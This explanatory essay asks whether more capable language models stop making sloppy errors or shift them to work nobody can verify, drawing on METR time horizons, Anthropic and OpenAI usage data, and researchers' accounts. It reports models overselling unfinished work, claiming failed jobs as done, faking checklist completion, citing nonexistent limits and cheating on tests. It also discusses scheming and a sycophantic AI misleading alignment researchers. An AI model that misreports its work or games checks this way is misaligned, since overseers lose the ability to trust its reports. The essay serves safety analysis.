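# Do more capable AI models stop making sloppy errors, or do the errors move to work nobody can check?

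## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes, and each generation makes fewer of them on any given task. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, disagree about what follows. Some conclude that careless errors will fade, and that the remaining danger will be a capable system that pursues the wrong goal. Others reply that people keep giving better models harder work, including work that nobody can check well, so unnoticed errors will persist at every level of capability. The disagreement matters in practice because AI developers already use models for part of the research on making later models safe.

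Suppose a company gives one model two jobs. The first is to write a program that moves customer records from an old database to a new one. The company has several hundred automatic tests for this program, so if a date of birth comes out wrong, a test fails within seconds and an engineer sees it. The second is to write a strategy memo on whether the company should open an office in Brazil. The memo reads well, but it will take some years to find out whether its advice was good. Even then it may not be clear, because competitors and exchange rates will have changed and nobody will be able to tell how much of the result came from the advice.

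A year later the company switches to a better model. The new program passes more of its tests at the first attempt, and the tests still catch most of what goes wrong. The new memo is harder to assess, because a manager who reads it cannot easily tell whether the model reasoned more carefully about Brazil or only wrote a memo that managers find more convincing.

Both changes are possible because of how developers train models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a set of tests, a person or another model. For the database program, high-scoring work is mostly good work, although models sometimes find ways to pass tests without doing the job. For the memo, the score reflects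 how good the memo seemed to the grader. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that this kind of training concentrates the remaining errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Kinds of failure

A *sloppy error*, or slop, is work that looks acceptable but is wrong or incomplete, where the system did not plan to cause harm. Examples include a memo that relies on a market survey nobody carried out, and a program that skips difficult records while the model reports the job as finished.

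*Goal-directed failure* is harm caused by a system competently pursuing an aim its developers did not intend. An example would be a trading system that earns its profit by evading the rules its developers wanted it to follow. *Scheming* is goal-directed failure in which the system hides its aim from the people overseeing it. Definitions of scheming vary. Bowkis and colleagues call an agent a schemer if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, whereas the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2023 report, used the word only for systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later.

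More skill should reduce sloppy errors, other things being equal, but it should also make goal-directed failures more dangerous. It therefore matters which kind a given mistake is, and that is not always clear. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "apparent-success-seeking" to mean a learned tendency to make work look successful whether or not it is. He doubts that any coherent misaligned goal lies behind it.

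### Checking the work

*Verification* means finding out whether a piece of work is correct, by test, proof, measurement or expert judgment. How well this can be done depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, following Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Crisp tasks*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. *Fuzzy tasks* depend on judgment, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

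*Benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls a task fuzzy "to the degree that it's hard to evaluate". A task can be hard to evaluate because its goal is unclear, or because it is hard to tell whether a clear goal has been met. The Brazil memo has both problems. The managers may not agree on whether they want growth or safety, and even if they did, they would have to wait years to find out whether they had achieved it.

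Anthropic's TASTE benchmark gives some idea of how much experts differ on such work. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, each labeled with the proposal that experienced safety researchers preferred. Anthropic's researchers looked for cases on which people agree and designed the benchmark to raise agreement, but they still estimated that human researchers match its labels only 77% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

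A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Nobody can write down exact rules for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, yet almost anyone can look and decide. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A majority vote among ten reviewers will remove many of their unrelated mistakes, but it will confirm an error that all ten make. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travelled. They widely accepted it without supporting evidence until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it.

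The *capability frontier* is the hardest set of tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. The *verification frontier* separates work that available checkers can judge reliably, with acceptable time and money, from work that they cannot. Sloppy errors do the most damage when a model can produce an answer that looks finished but the checkers cannot judge it.

The best-known measure of the capability frontier is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours and fails on the rest. A model with a longer 50% horizon still fails on about half of the tasks at that length.

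Length is a poor guide to how hard a task is to check. Rewriting a large program to match an existing one may take weeks but still be easy to verify, because the two programs can run side by side, while choosing between two research proposals takes an afternoon, and even experts may be unable to judge the choice. Time-horizon benchmarks also tend to leave out work that is hard to grade, because every task has to be graded. *Benchmarking real work* argues that long software projects done by people contain more fuzzy work than HCAST, a widely used set of software tasks, so the horizon measured on HCAST may overstate what a model can do on a real project of the same length. The post describes its evidence that models do worse on manually graded tasks as anecdotal.

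The verification frontier is also not really a single line, because tasks can be hard to verify in different ways. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, another LessWrong post, compares dividing tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" to dividing birds into ravens and everything else. One commenter on the post expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the other hard ones. A company can check more of these tasks by spending more on reviewers, but more money would not help much with the Brazil memo.

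The last term is the *undetected error rate*, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong without anyone noticing. It depends on how often the model makes errors and how often checkers catch them.

### Wentworth's scenario

The dispute in its present form began with John Wentworth's January 2025 post, *The Case Against AI Control Research*. Wentworth is an independent researcher who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He considers a simplified future in which an early, roughly human-level AI greatly speeds up research, and a superintelligence, far more capable than people, comes later. He assumes that the superintelligence would very probably kill or disempower humanity unless somebody solved certain technical problems before building it. Many laboratories hope the early AI will help solve those problems. Wentworth describes how this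 plan goes wrong.

1. A laboratory builds the early AI, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces a plausible proposal that is wrong, and the proposal looks fine at first glance.
2. The proposal is hard to verify. The team cannot build a superintelligence to try it out without risking everyone's life, and the team's own experience comes from aligning much weaker systems.
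3. The laboratory concludes that it has solved the problem, and relies on the proposal.
4. The laboratory uses its AI to build a stronger system. By the time anyone discovers the error, if anyone does, it is too late to correct it.

Neither the people nor the AI in this story intend the outcome. In one of Wentworth's variants, the AI is sycophantic and supplies clever arguments for whatever ideas the team already favours. In another, the researchers ask the AI to attack its own proposal, and it gives them subtly flawed reassurance, because an argument that satisfies these particular researchers is much easier to find than a solution. In a third, somebody examines the AI with good tools and correctly concludes that it is not scheming, but its proposal may still not work. Some variants have little to do with the AI's errors. In these, the laboratory's leaders want the alignment team mainly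 for appearances, or a large organisation carries out a crude version of a good plan.

Wentworth reports that many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% to 20% because that is roughly how likely they think an early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for that event alone, but thinks most of the total risk lies elsewhere, chiefly in the path just described. He extrapolates this from how the major laboratories behave today and offers no calculation, so "more probable than scheming" is one researcher's judgment. The scenario also requires an AI that can help build a stronger system but cannot align it. Wentworth expects this combination because he thinks skill on problems with checkable answers will not carry over to alignment, but his critics doubt that it is stable.

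Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, took up the argument the next month in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) and found it plausible, partly because of his own experience. When he asked models for help with new mathematics, he got proofs that looked right but assumed the conclusion in one of their steps. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he needed even longer to find the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1. These models date from 2024, so his experience illustrates the worry but is weak evidence about how current models do mathematics. He suggested asking for a version of the proof that a computer can check, but no such version exists for a strategy memo or for most arguments about what a superintelligence would do.

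The argument has since reached experimenters and government advisers. A February 2026 post, *Agenda reflection testing automated alignment*, credits Wentworth's slop argument as a main inspiration for a paper on how to tell whether automated alignment research will fail. Three months later, Bowkis and colleagues described three ways such research could go wrong. A scheming AI could sabotage it. The AI and its human colleagues could fail to find a solution and know that they had failed. Or the research could look compelling but contain critical undetected errors, leaving the laboratory wrongly confident. Their paper concerns only the undetected errors and argues that these could lead to disaster even if no AI schemes and the researchers check carefully.

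### Three claims about errors

People who say that "errors are going away" may mean any of three things:

- Errors become rarer on a fixed task.
- Errors become rarer in actual use.
- Undetected errors become rarer in actual use.

These can differ, as in this invented example. An older model gets 10% of routine tasks wrong and would get 50% of a set of hard tasks wrong, so a company gives it only routine work. A newer model gets 4% of the routine tasks and 12% of the hard ones wrong, so the company gives it both. Reviewers catch 90% of the errors in routine work and 40% of those in hard work, and they never reject correct work.

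| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Work handed over | 1,000 routine tasks | 500 routine and 500 hard tasks |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 80 (20 routine, 60 hard) |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 90 | 42 (18 routine, 24 hard) |
| Errors that nobody notices | 10 | 38 |
| Undetected error rate | 1.1% of 910 accepted outputs | 4.0% of 958 accepted outputs |

The newer model is better at every task, and errors in actual use fall from 10% to 8%. But the undetected error rate rises almost fourfold, because the remaining errors have moved to hard work, which the reviewers check poorly. If the newer model got 20% of the hard tasks wrong, still far fewer than the older model's 50%, errors in use would rise too, to 12%. If instead the reviewers caught 90% of the errors in hard work as well, the undetected error rate would fall below its old level, to 0.9%. The result therefore depends on which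 tasks people hand over and how well they can check them, and a model's score on a fixed set of tasks doesn't measure either. The table also leaves out the mistakes that the company's staff made on the hard tasks before the newer model took them over, some of which also went unnoticed.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks put the same questions to successive models, so they measure errors on a fixed task. Greenblatt warns against drawing broader conclusions from them about misbehaviour, because misbehaviour shows up most on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and those tasks change as models improve. Measuring errors in use requires records of what people ask models to do and how the work turns out. The undetected error rate is the hardest to measure, since those errors are missing from every record. Researchers can estimate it by rechecking accepted work with a better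 checker, or by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. Bowkis and colleagues propose a planted-error experiment in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a body of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to catch them.

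## The argument that sloppiness is weakness and fades as models improve

Many people expect careless errors to fade because they see sloppy work as a sign that a system is not yet good enough. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. A system that produces slop is a system that does not work well.
2. Developers earn money by making systems work, so they will keep reducing slop.
3. A system able to do the most dangerous things, such as taking power from people, must already be past sloppiness.
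4. What remains at that point is goal-directed failure.

If companies will remove slop for their own reasons, safety researchers add little by working on it and should probably study scheming instead. Steps 3 and 4 are predictions about systems more capable than today's. The claims that slop is weakness and that commercial pressure removes it also apply to current models, so people can already test them.

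### Slop as another word for weakness

Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* proposes that safety researchers help reduce slop, even if that means publishing techniques that make models more capable in general. A commenter objected that Demski was treating power and sloppiness as two separate scales: "I don't see any difference between 'AIs that produce slop' and 'weak AIs'." If "weak" replaces "sloppy", the proposal becomes a plan to build very powerful AI now so that it can solve the alignment problem, which most safety researchers would reject. Researchers who only want a less sloppy model could wait six months for the companies to build one, but they would be no safer.

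The commenter also questioned Wentworth's scenario, in which a laboratory uses its sloppy AI to build a stronger one. If the AI's safety proposals sound good but don't work, its proposals for improving AI should fail in the same way, and the laboratory would never get its stronger system. The commenter added that causing human extinction is difficult, so an AI that does it can't be all that sloppy.

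Demski answered that the sloppy AI and the schemer are different systems. The sloppy AI persuades people to adopt inadequate safety measures but never takes over itself. People go on building more powerful models, and a few development cycles later one of those models is a schemer. He also thinks a sloppy AI could speed up AI research, because researchers can quickly test whether a proposed change improves a model's current performance and discard the many that don't. Testing a change's long-term effects is much harder, so harmful changes that appear to work can survive.

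His main reply was that models are becoming convincing faster than they are becoming truthful. He thinks current training methods bring out convincing, flattering and rationalising answers, and he does not assume that a brilliant system lies behind them. Many people expected "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, to reverse this trend, but his own use of them up to early 2025 suggested that they had not.

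Demski gave the example of a developer who tried a tool that builds a whole application from a short description. After a few simple tests, the developer said it was like magic. Over the next few hours the enthusiasm faded, and the developer decided that the toolmakers had tuned it for the examples people try first. Demski expects later tools to impress people for days, then weeks, and eventually months or years before anyone finds the faults. He says this rests on the big assumption that toolmakers can get there by optimising for feedback without solving the underlying problem, which is that models extrapolate badly.

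Demski's experience with mathematical proofs gives him some support. He had expected models that couldn't prove a new result to write valid steps and stop short of the conclusion, but they assumed the conclusion along the way. Lack of skill explains why they had no proof, but not why they wrote something that looked like one. Demski could think of several explanations and was not sure which was right. He called it a well-established trend that models gain more in convincingness than in truthfulness, but his evidence was his own use of a few models and one developer's story.

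The commenter is right in the sense that a model that writes sloppy memos is weak at writing memos. But that is true by definition, and it does not follow that the memos will improve when the model gets better at programming. Whether they improve depends on why the model produces slop. If it cannot do better, more ability should help. If training rewarded work that looked finished and never rewarded the extra effort, a more able model could go on producing slop. The commenter considered this second possibility and replied that such an AI is still "mediocre in effect". That is a fair description of its output today, but whether the output will improve depends on the cause.

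The commenter also doubted that slop matters much to the final outcome. The commenter expected people to learn to build a superintelligence before they learn to align one, because trial and error works for building it. Early AI may fail to solve alignment by giving convincing wrong answers, by answering "I don't know" or by being misaligned, and in each case somebody will build the superintelligence anyway. The commenter added that some developers already believe mistakenly that they have solved the problem, without an AI misleading them. Demski accepted that this was a significant point. His position depends on an honest "I don't know" being much better than a convincing error, which is only true if the laboratories would slow down on hearing it.

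Others in the discussion debated how much work on reducing slop could favour safety. One participant, giving a personal reading of Demski's argument, had in mind techniques that would bring forward the abilities useful to safety research by three days for every day they brought forward dangerous ones. The commenter put the ratio at one to one, arguing that sloppy models lack a coherent and correct understanding of complex subjects, and that this lack is also the main thing keeping current systems from being dangerous. The participant mostly agreed that this understanding is what models lack, but thought an AI could have it in one complex field without having it in all of them.

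### What commercial pressure has and has not fixed

Fourteen months later, Greenblatt described much stronger models in similar terms. In the Redwood Research post that introduced the phrase "apparent-success-seeking", he reports on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. His impression is that models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check.

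In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert code to a different method of running several operations at once, allow interruptions at various points, and test the result. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It did not add the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the model said it had kept the old code for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt then told it to remove the old versions, it removed only some and did not mention the rest.

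Other cases follow the same pattern. A model ran a script to set up new computers and reported the job as done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. Another model wrote test questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions contained the answer to one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neat sample, but it pointed out the fault immediately when he asked whether there were any problems.

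That last detail bears on whether slop is weakness, because a model that can name a fault when asked has the ability to find it. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. But the question hints that something is wrong, and a model may look for the fault only after that hint. A reader on the Redwood Research blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess its work accurately. Greenblatt's post offers no general test, and he writes that for many of his examples he can't tell how much is due to poor ability and how much to misalignment.

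He tried several remedies for the unfinished work. Written instructions to be thorough often didn't work. He added a checklist, then a second AI to review the work, and then a mechanism that kept the model running until it produced a sentence promising that it had completed the checklist. The model sometimes produced the sentence without completing the checklist. It also cited nonexistent time limits as a reason to stop. His final arrangement mostly fixes the problem but makes the work slower and more bloated. In the cases where he found the problems worst, fixes designed for the particular fault resolved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of another, and he doubts a general-purpose version would have done as well.

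These are one researcher's observations, and Greenblatt says his way of working probably makes the problems more common. He often gives models very difficult research tasks and lets groups of them run for long periods without supervision. He expects the problems to be much less common in ordinary software work that a person follows closely. He has heard, only second-hand, that OpenAI's Codex, a programming system, oversells its work less but is also less competent on vaguely specified tasks. If so, a more competent system can be a sloppier one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that sloppiness is weakness. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic trained its models more heavily on tasks that are hard to grade, which may have made them both better at such tasks and more inclined to game them.

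Newer models do seem to have fixed part of the problem. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5. He attributes most of this improvement to a larger context window, the amount of text a model can work with at one time, which grew from 200,000 to 1 million tokens (short pieces of text). Models tend to start leaving tasks incomplete after they have used much of the window, so a larger window postpones the problem. But he also saw far more blatant cheating from Opus 4.6, in well over half of attempts on some kinds of task. He thinks much of this increase may have come from his giving models harder tasks without a clean automatic test, which he started doing at about the same time.

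Greenblatt could judge Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, only from Anthropic's published documents. Anthropic described it as its best-aligned model to date by a significant margin. Greenblatt guessed that it was somewhat better on the problems he had seen, but not hugely better. He noted that it still cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. He found this somewhat alarming because he assumes Anthropic was trying to lower the rate. He also thinks a company may improve its own measures of good behaviour without improving behaviour in the unusual situations those measures cover poorly.

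Still, his forecast is fairly favourable to the view that slop fades. He gives about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually gone. Both figures are for tasks that are as hard for future models, as difficult to check and as far from typical use as his tasks are for Opus 4.6. He is more confident that models will no longer stop work early for no good reason than that they will no longer oversell. The year ends in April 2027, so the forecast is still open.

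The forecast has a large exception for tasks that are very difficult to check, where Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist. He means fuzzy work that no program can test, where the concepts may be confusing and checking may take almost as much effort as doing the job. He also expects the behaviour, with less confidence, on tasks that an expert with AI help could not review quickly, and in a subtler form on some easier ones.

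The exception follows from how he expects companies to fix the problem. A company that wants models to speed up its own AI development could collect better grades for the relevant tasks, if those tasks are reasonably easy to check, or direct its research toward targets that are easy to measure. Either would remove much of the commercial cost of slop but do little for safety research that is hard to check. Better general training methods might fix more, though he thinks they would do little by default against a scheming AI. Companies may also train models directly on customers' work, because that is where complaints arise. Greenblatt warns that this could teach a model to care about whether people in the real world catch its shortcuts. He expects commercial incentives to help, perhaps a good deal, but not to solve the problem.

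He uses the name "Slopolis" for a future in which even highly capable AIs produce work in hard-to-check areas that looks good but is poor. He acknowledges that greater capability seems like it should fix this, but he thinks the problem could last for as long as people have trouble grading such work. At the beginning of 2025 he expected blatant and increasingly sophisticated cheating to be the main problem when AI systems fully automate AI research, but by April 2026 he thought Slopolis was more likely.

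### Time horizons and cheating

The strongest evidence that errors fade comes from tasks with a clear test of success. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has models attempt the same tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but the overall increase was still very large. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

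METR derives these horizons from a curve that relates a model's success rate to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

odds of success = (H ÷ t)^k

Here H is the 50% horizon, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds of success are one to one, or 50%. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which a model reaches only on tasks shorter than H, and much shorter if k is small.

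A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be very far apart. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, on an earlier version of its task set, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. The Claude model was more likely to finish a long job, but it had no advantage for someone who needed an 80% success rate.

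These two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a k of about 0.6. On a curve with that k, a model whose 50% horizon is 4 hours fails on about 30% of one-hour tasks. If the horizon grows to 16 hours, the failure rate on those tasks falls to about 16%. Reaching 99% success would take a 50% horizon of roughly 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Real models may not follow the same curve as they improve, and their reliability has also been rising. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. But a fourfold increase in the 50% horizon can still leave half of the old errors on a fixed task.

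METR also has to decide what counts as success. Some models pass a task's automatic test in a way its designers did not intend, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test. In June 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Counting attempts that cheated as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. METR does not consider the figures robust, and two of them are far above the 16 hours that its tasks can measure reliably.

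The spread affects how well the horizons measure slop. This kind of cheating makes failed work look successful, which is also what Greenblatt describes. An evaluator who accepts every pass would record a model that cheats more as making fewer errors. METR looked for the cheating and showed how much it affected the horizons, but companies that use the same model for their own work may have only the test result to go by.

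Someone who gives successive models the same kind of software task, with a sound test, can expect fewer failures from each generation. This improvement is valuable, and the argument that slop fades predicts it. But METR's time horizon counts an attempt as a failure whether the model reports that it could not finish or falsely claims success. The false claim is much worse for the person relying on the work, because the failure may go unnoticed.

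METR's figures for the 50% time horizon roughly doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. In Greenblatt's use, the newer model left work unfinished less often, mainly because of its larger context window, but it cheated more often. Most of the other problems seemed to him about the same, although his tasks had changed, which made the comparison hard.

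## The argument that people hand over harder tasks as models improve

Greenblatt began giving models harder tasks at about the time he switched to Opus 4.6. People who doubt that slop will fade expect most users to do something similar. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. People hand over tasks up to the point where a model becomes too unreliable for them.
2. As models improve, that point moves to longer and harder tasks.
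3. People's ability to check the work improves more slowly.
4. People therefore end up handing over work that nobody can check well, and errors in it go unnoticed however capable the model is.

The argument depends on checking improving more slowly than the models do. If people always gave models work at the edge of the models' ability and could check all of it, errors would stay common, but people would find them and lose only the time it takes to redo the work.

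The limit of what a model can do is also separate from the limit of what people can check. Errors start to go unnoticed when people hand over work they can't check, and a model can reach the limit of its ability long before or long after that point.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented and do not describe any real model or team. A model has a 50% horizon of h hours, and a user gives it a task that would take a skilled person t hours. Its chance of success is

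success = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

This is the curve METR uses, with k set to 1. A task a quarter as long as the horizon h has a success rate of 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. Users accept 80% reliability, so they hand over tasks of h/4 hours. Reviewers catch every error in tasks of up to two hours. In a longer task of t hours, they catch 2/t of the errors, or half in a four-hour task. They never reject correct work.

| 50% horizon | Length of task handed over | Wrong outputs per 100 | Errors that reviewers catch | Errors that nobody notices | Undetected error rate |
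|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 20 | 10 | 10 | 11.1% of 90 accepted outputs |
| 64 hours | 16 hours | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 17.9% of 97.5 accepted outputs |

The horizon grows 64-fold, but the error rate stays at 20% because users hand over longer tasks each time the model improves. Reviewers catch every error until the horizon passes eight hours and tasks become longer than two hours. After that, the share of outputs with unnoticed errors rises from 0% to 10% and then to 17.5%.

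A general formula shows where this ends. Let e be the error rate that users tolerate (here 0.2) and c the longest task on which reviewers catch everything (here two hours). Users then hand over tasks of h × e/(1 − e) hours, and reviewers miss a share 1 − c/t of the errors. Multiplying e by that share gives the unnoticed errors as a fraction of all outputs:

u = e − c(1 − e)/h

The formula applies once tasks are longer than c. If h keeps growing and c does not, the last term shrinks toward zero and u approaches e. The rate of unnoticed errors then levels off at the error rate users chose to accept, and further gains in capability do not lower it. If c grows as fast as h, the last term does not shrink, and reviewers who could catch every error before can still do so.

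Users would probably object to this if they could see it, but they see only the errors that reviewers catch, which fall from 20 in every 100 outputs to 10 and then to 2.5. A manager who judged the model by the share of work reviewers sent back would think it had become eight times more reliable, and might well hand over even longer tasks. Once the horizon passes eight hours in this example, a manager who plans to stop lengthening tasks when 20% of the work comes back will never stop, because reviewers send back a smaller share as tasks get longer. Real users learn about some missed errors later, when a program crashes or a customer complains, though with the Brazil memo that could take years.

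The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table shows how many wrong outputs in every 100 go unnoticed when only one assumption changes.

| What changes | 1-hour horizon | 16 hours | 64 hours | 256 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| k is 0.6 instead of 1 | 0 | 0 | 13.7 | 18.4 |
| Reviewers' two-hour limit doubles each time the horizon quadruples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
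| Users demand 99% reliability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Users hand over only 15-minute tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If tasks stay at 15 minutes, the error rate falls from 20% at a one-hour horizon to about 0.4% at 64 hours. People who expect slop to fade are thinking of this kind of improvement. Users who demand 99% reliability hand over tasks only 1/99 as long as the horizon, so no errors escape checking until the horizon passes 198 hours, and even then at most one output in 100 is wrong.

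If k is 0.6, the value implied by METR's two horizons for Opus 4.5, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. A user who wants 80% reliability can then hand over tasks only about a tenth as long as the model's 50% horizon, which postpones the problem. Better checking also postpones it, but if reviewers improve more slowly than the model, errors eventually get past them.

The example treats length as a measure of how hard work is to check, which is a large simplification. For work like the Brazil memo, reviewers miss errors from the start.

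### Why fixed tests can miss the problem

The example also doesn't distinguish obvious failures from failures that look like successes. Greenblatt thinks the second kind is concentrated near the limit of what a model can do, so he distrusts comparisons of successive models on a fixed set of tasks. This is one of his reasons for doubting that Mythos Preview improved as much as Anthropic reported. In the Redwood Research post on his work with Claude, he adds that behaviour near the limit would mostly get worse as models become more capable, without specific efforts to prevent it.

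If he is right, the worked example is too optimistic. A user who keeps giving models work near the limit of their ability would get as many errors as before, but more of them would look like finished work, and reviewers would catch fewer than in the example. He describes much of his account as a guess.

The point may also help explain why people disagree so much about the same models. Greenblatt thinks his unusual way of using them accounts for part, but not all, of the gap between his experience and Anthropic's descriptions.

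### Whether people do hand over harder work

AI companies have started to publish relevant data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents, AI systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. Many of the interactions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The paper measured how long Claude Code worked each time before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

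The median length of these turns was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. The researchers would have expected a jump with each release if better models were the only cause. They suggest that experienced users were also gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks while the product itself improved. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and the researchers think people may also have returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Running time is a rough guide to difficulty, because a more capable model can finish the same task faster.

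Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring the tasks themselves. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, using real job postings as a guide. The estimated value of the average session rose 27% over the period.

People also asked for different kinds of work. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. People can usually check a code fix by running the program, but they often have no such test for a written document or an analysis. The shift fits the argument that people move toward work that is harder to check, although some of it may come from new users with different jobs.

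The 27% rise is much smaller than the growth in time horizons, which roughly tripled between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the rise is in estimated price rather than task length, and Anthropic calls its price estimates coarse. Still, the figures suggest that ordinary users do not lengthen their tasks in proportion to the horizon, although the worked example assumes they do.

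Researchers inside AI companies seem to go further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a shift toward handing agents longer and higher-level tasks. Success rates, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

A follow-up report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives success rates for agents working on their own:

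| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

These figures suggest that people also hand over tasks a model does not do reliably. OpenAI's researchers were giving agents tasks of four to eight hours when the agents could complete about one in eight alone. This can be sensible if the researcher watches the work and steps in, or if little is lost when an attempt fails. In the worked example, reviewers see only the finished output. A person who follows the work can correct an error early, but one who has to intervene in half of the long tasks is also doing part of the work.

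Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's October figures, using the middle of each range of task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and a k of about 0.66. On that curve, agents would succeed alone 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long. This rough estimate uses only two points and extends the curve well beyond them, but it suggests that an OpenAI researcher who insisted on 80% unaided success would still be handing over work short enough to check.

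In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's horizons suggest. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts would predict. One reason he gives is that benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can grade.

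If Naam is right, it will take longer for the tasks people hand over to become too hard for reviewers to check. But his explanation also partly supports the argument about harder tasks, because much of the messy work that benchmarks leave out is hard to check too.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement in its success rates may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit agents, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. But they may also have started handing over harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

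Neither company's data can show how many errors went unnoticed. OpenAI's September analysis covers only tasks whose outcome the company could establish. That is a reasonable way to calculate a success rate, but it excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, which matter most to this argument.

Anthropic had a similar problem because it could not see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away. It counted a session as a verified success only if a classifier judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was hard evidence, such as a passing test or the user's explicit confirmation. Among users whom a classifier rated intermediate or better at the task, 91% to 92% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 28% to 33% were verified successes. Part of that gap is partial successes, and many of the other sessions may have gone well without producing hard evidence.

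### How much reliability people demand

The most direct objection is that most people stay well within what models can do. Anthropic's researchers concluded from their February data that models can handle much more autonomy than people give them, a gap they call a "deployment overhang". They noted that METR put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. They cautioned that the two figures are not directly comparable, since METR measures how long a task would take a person and the Claude Code figure measures how long the model ran.

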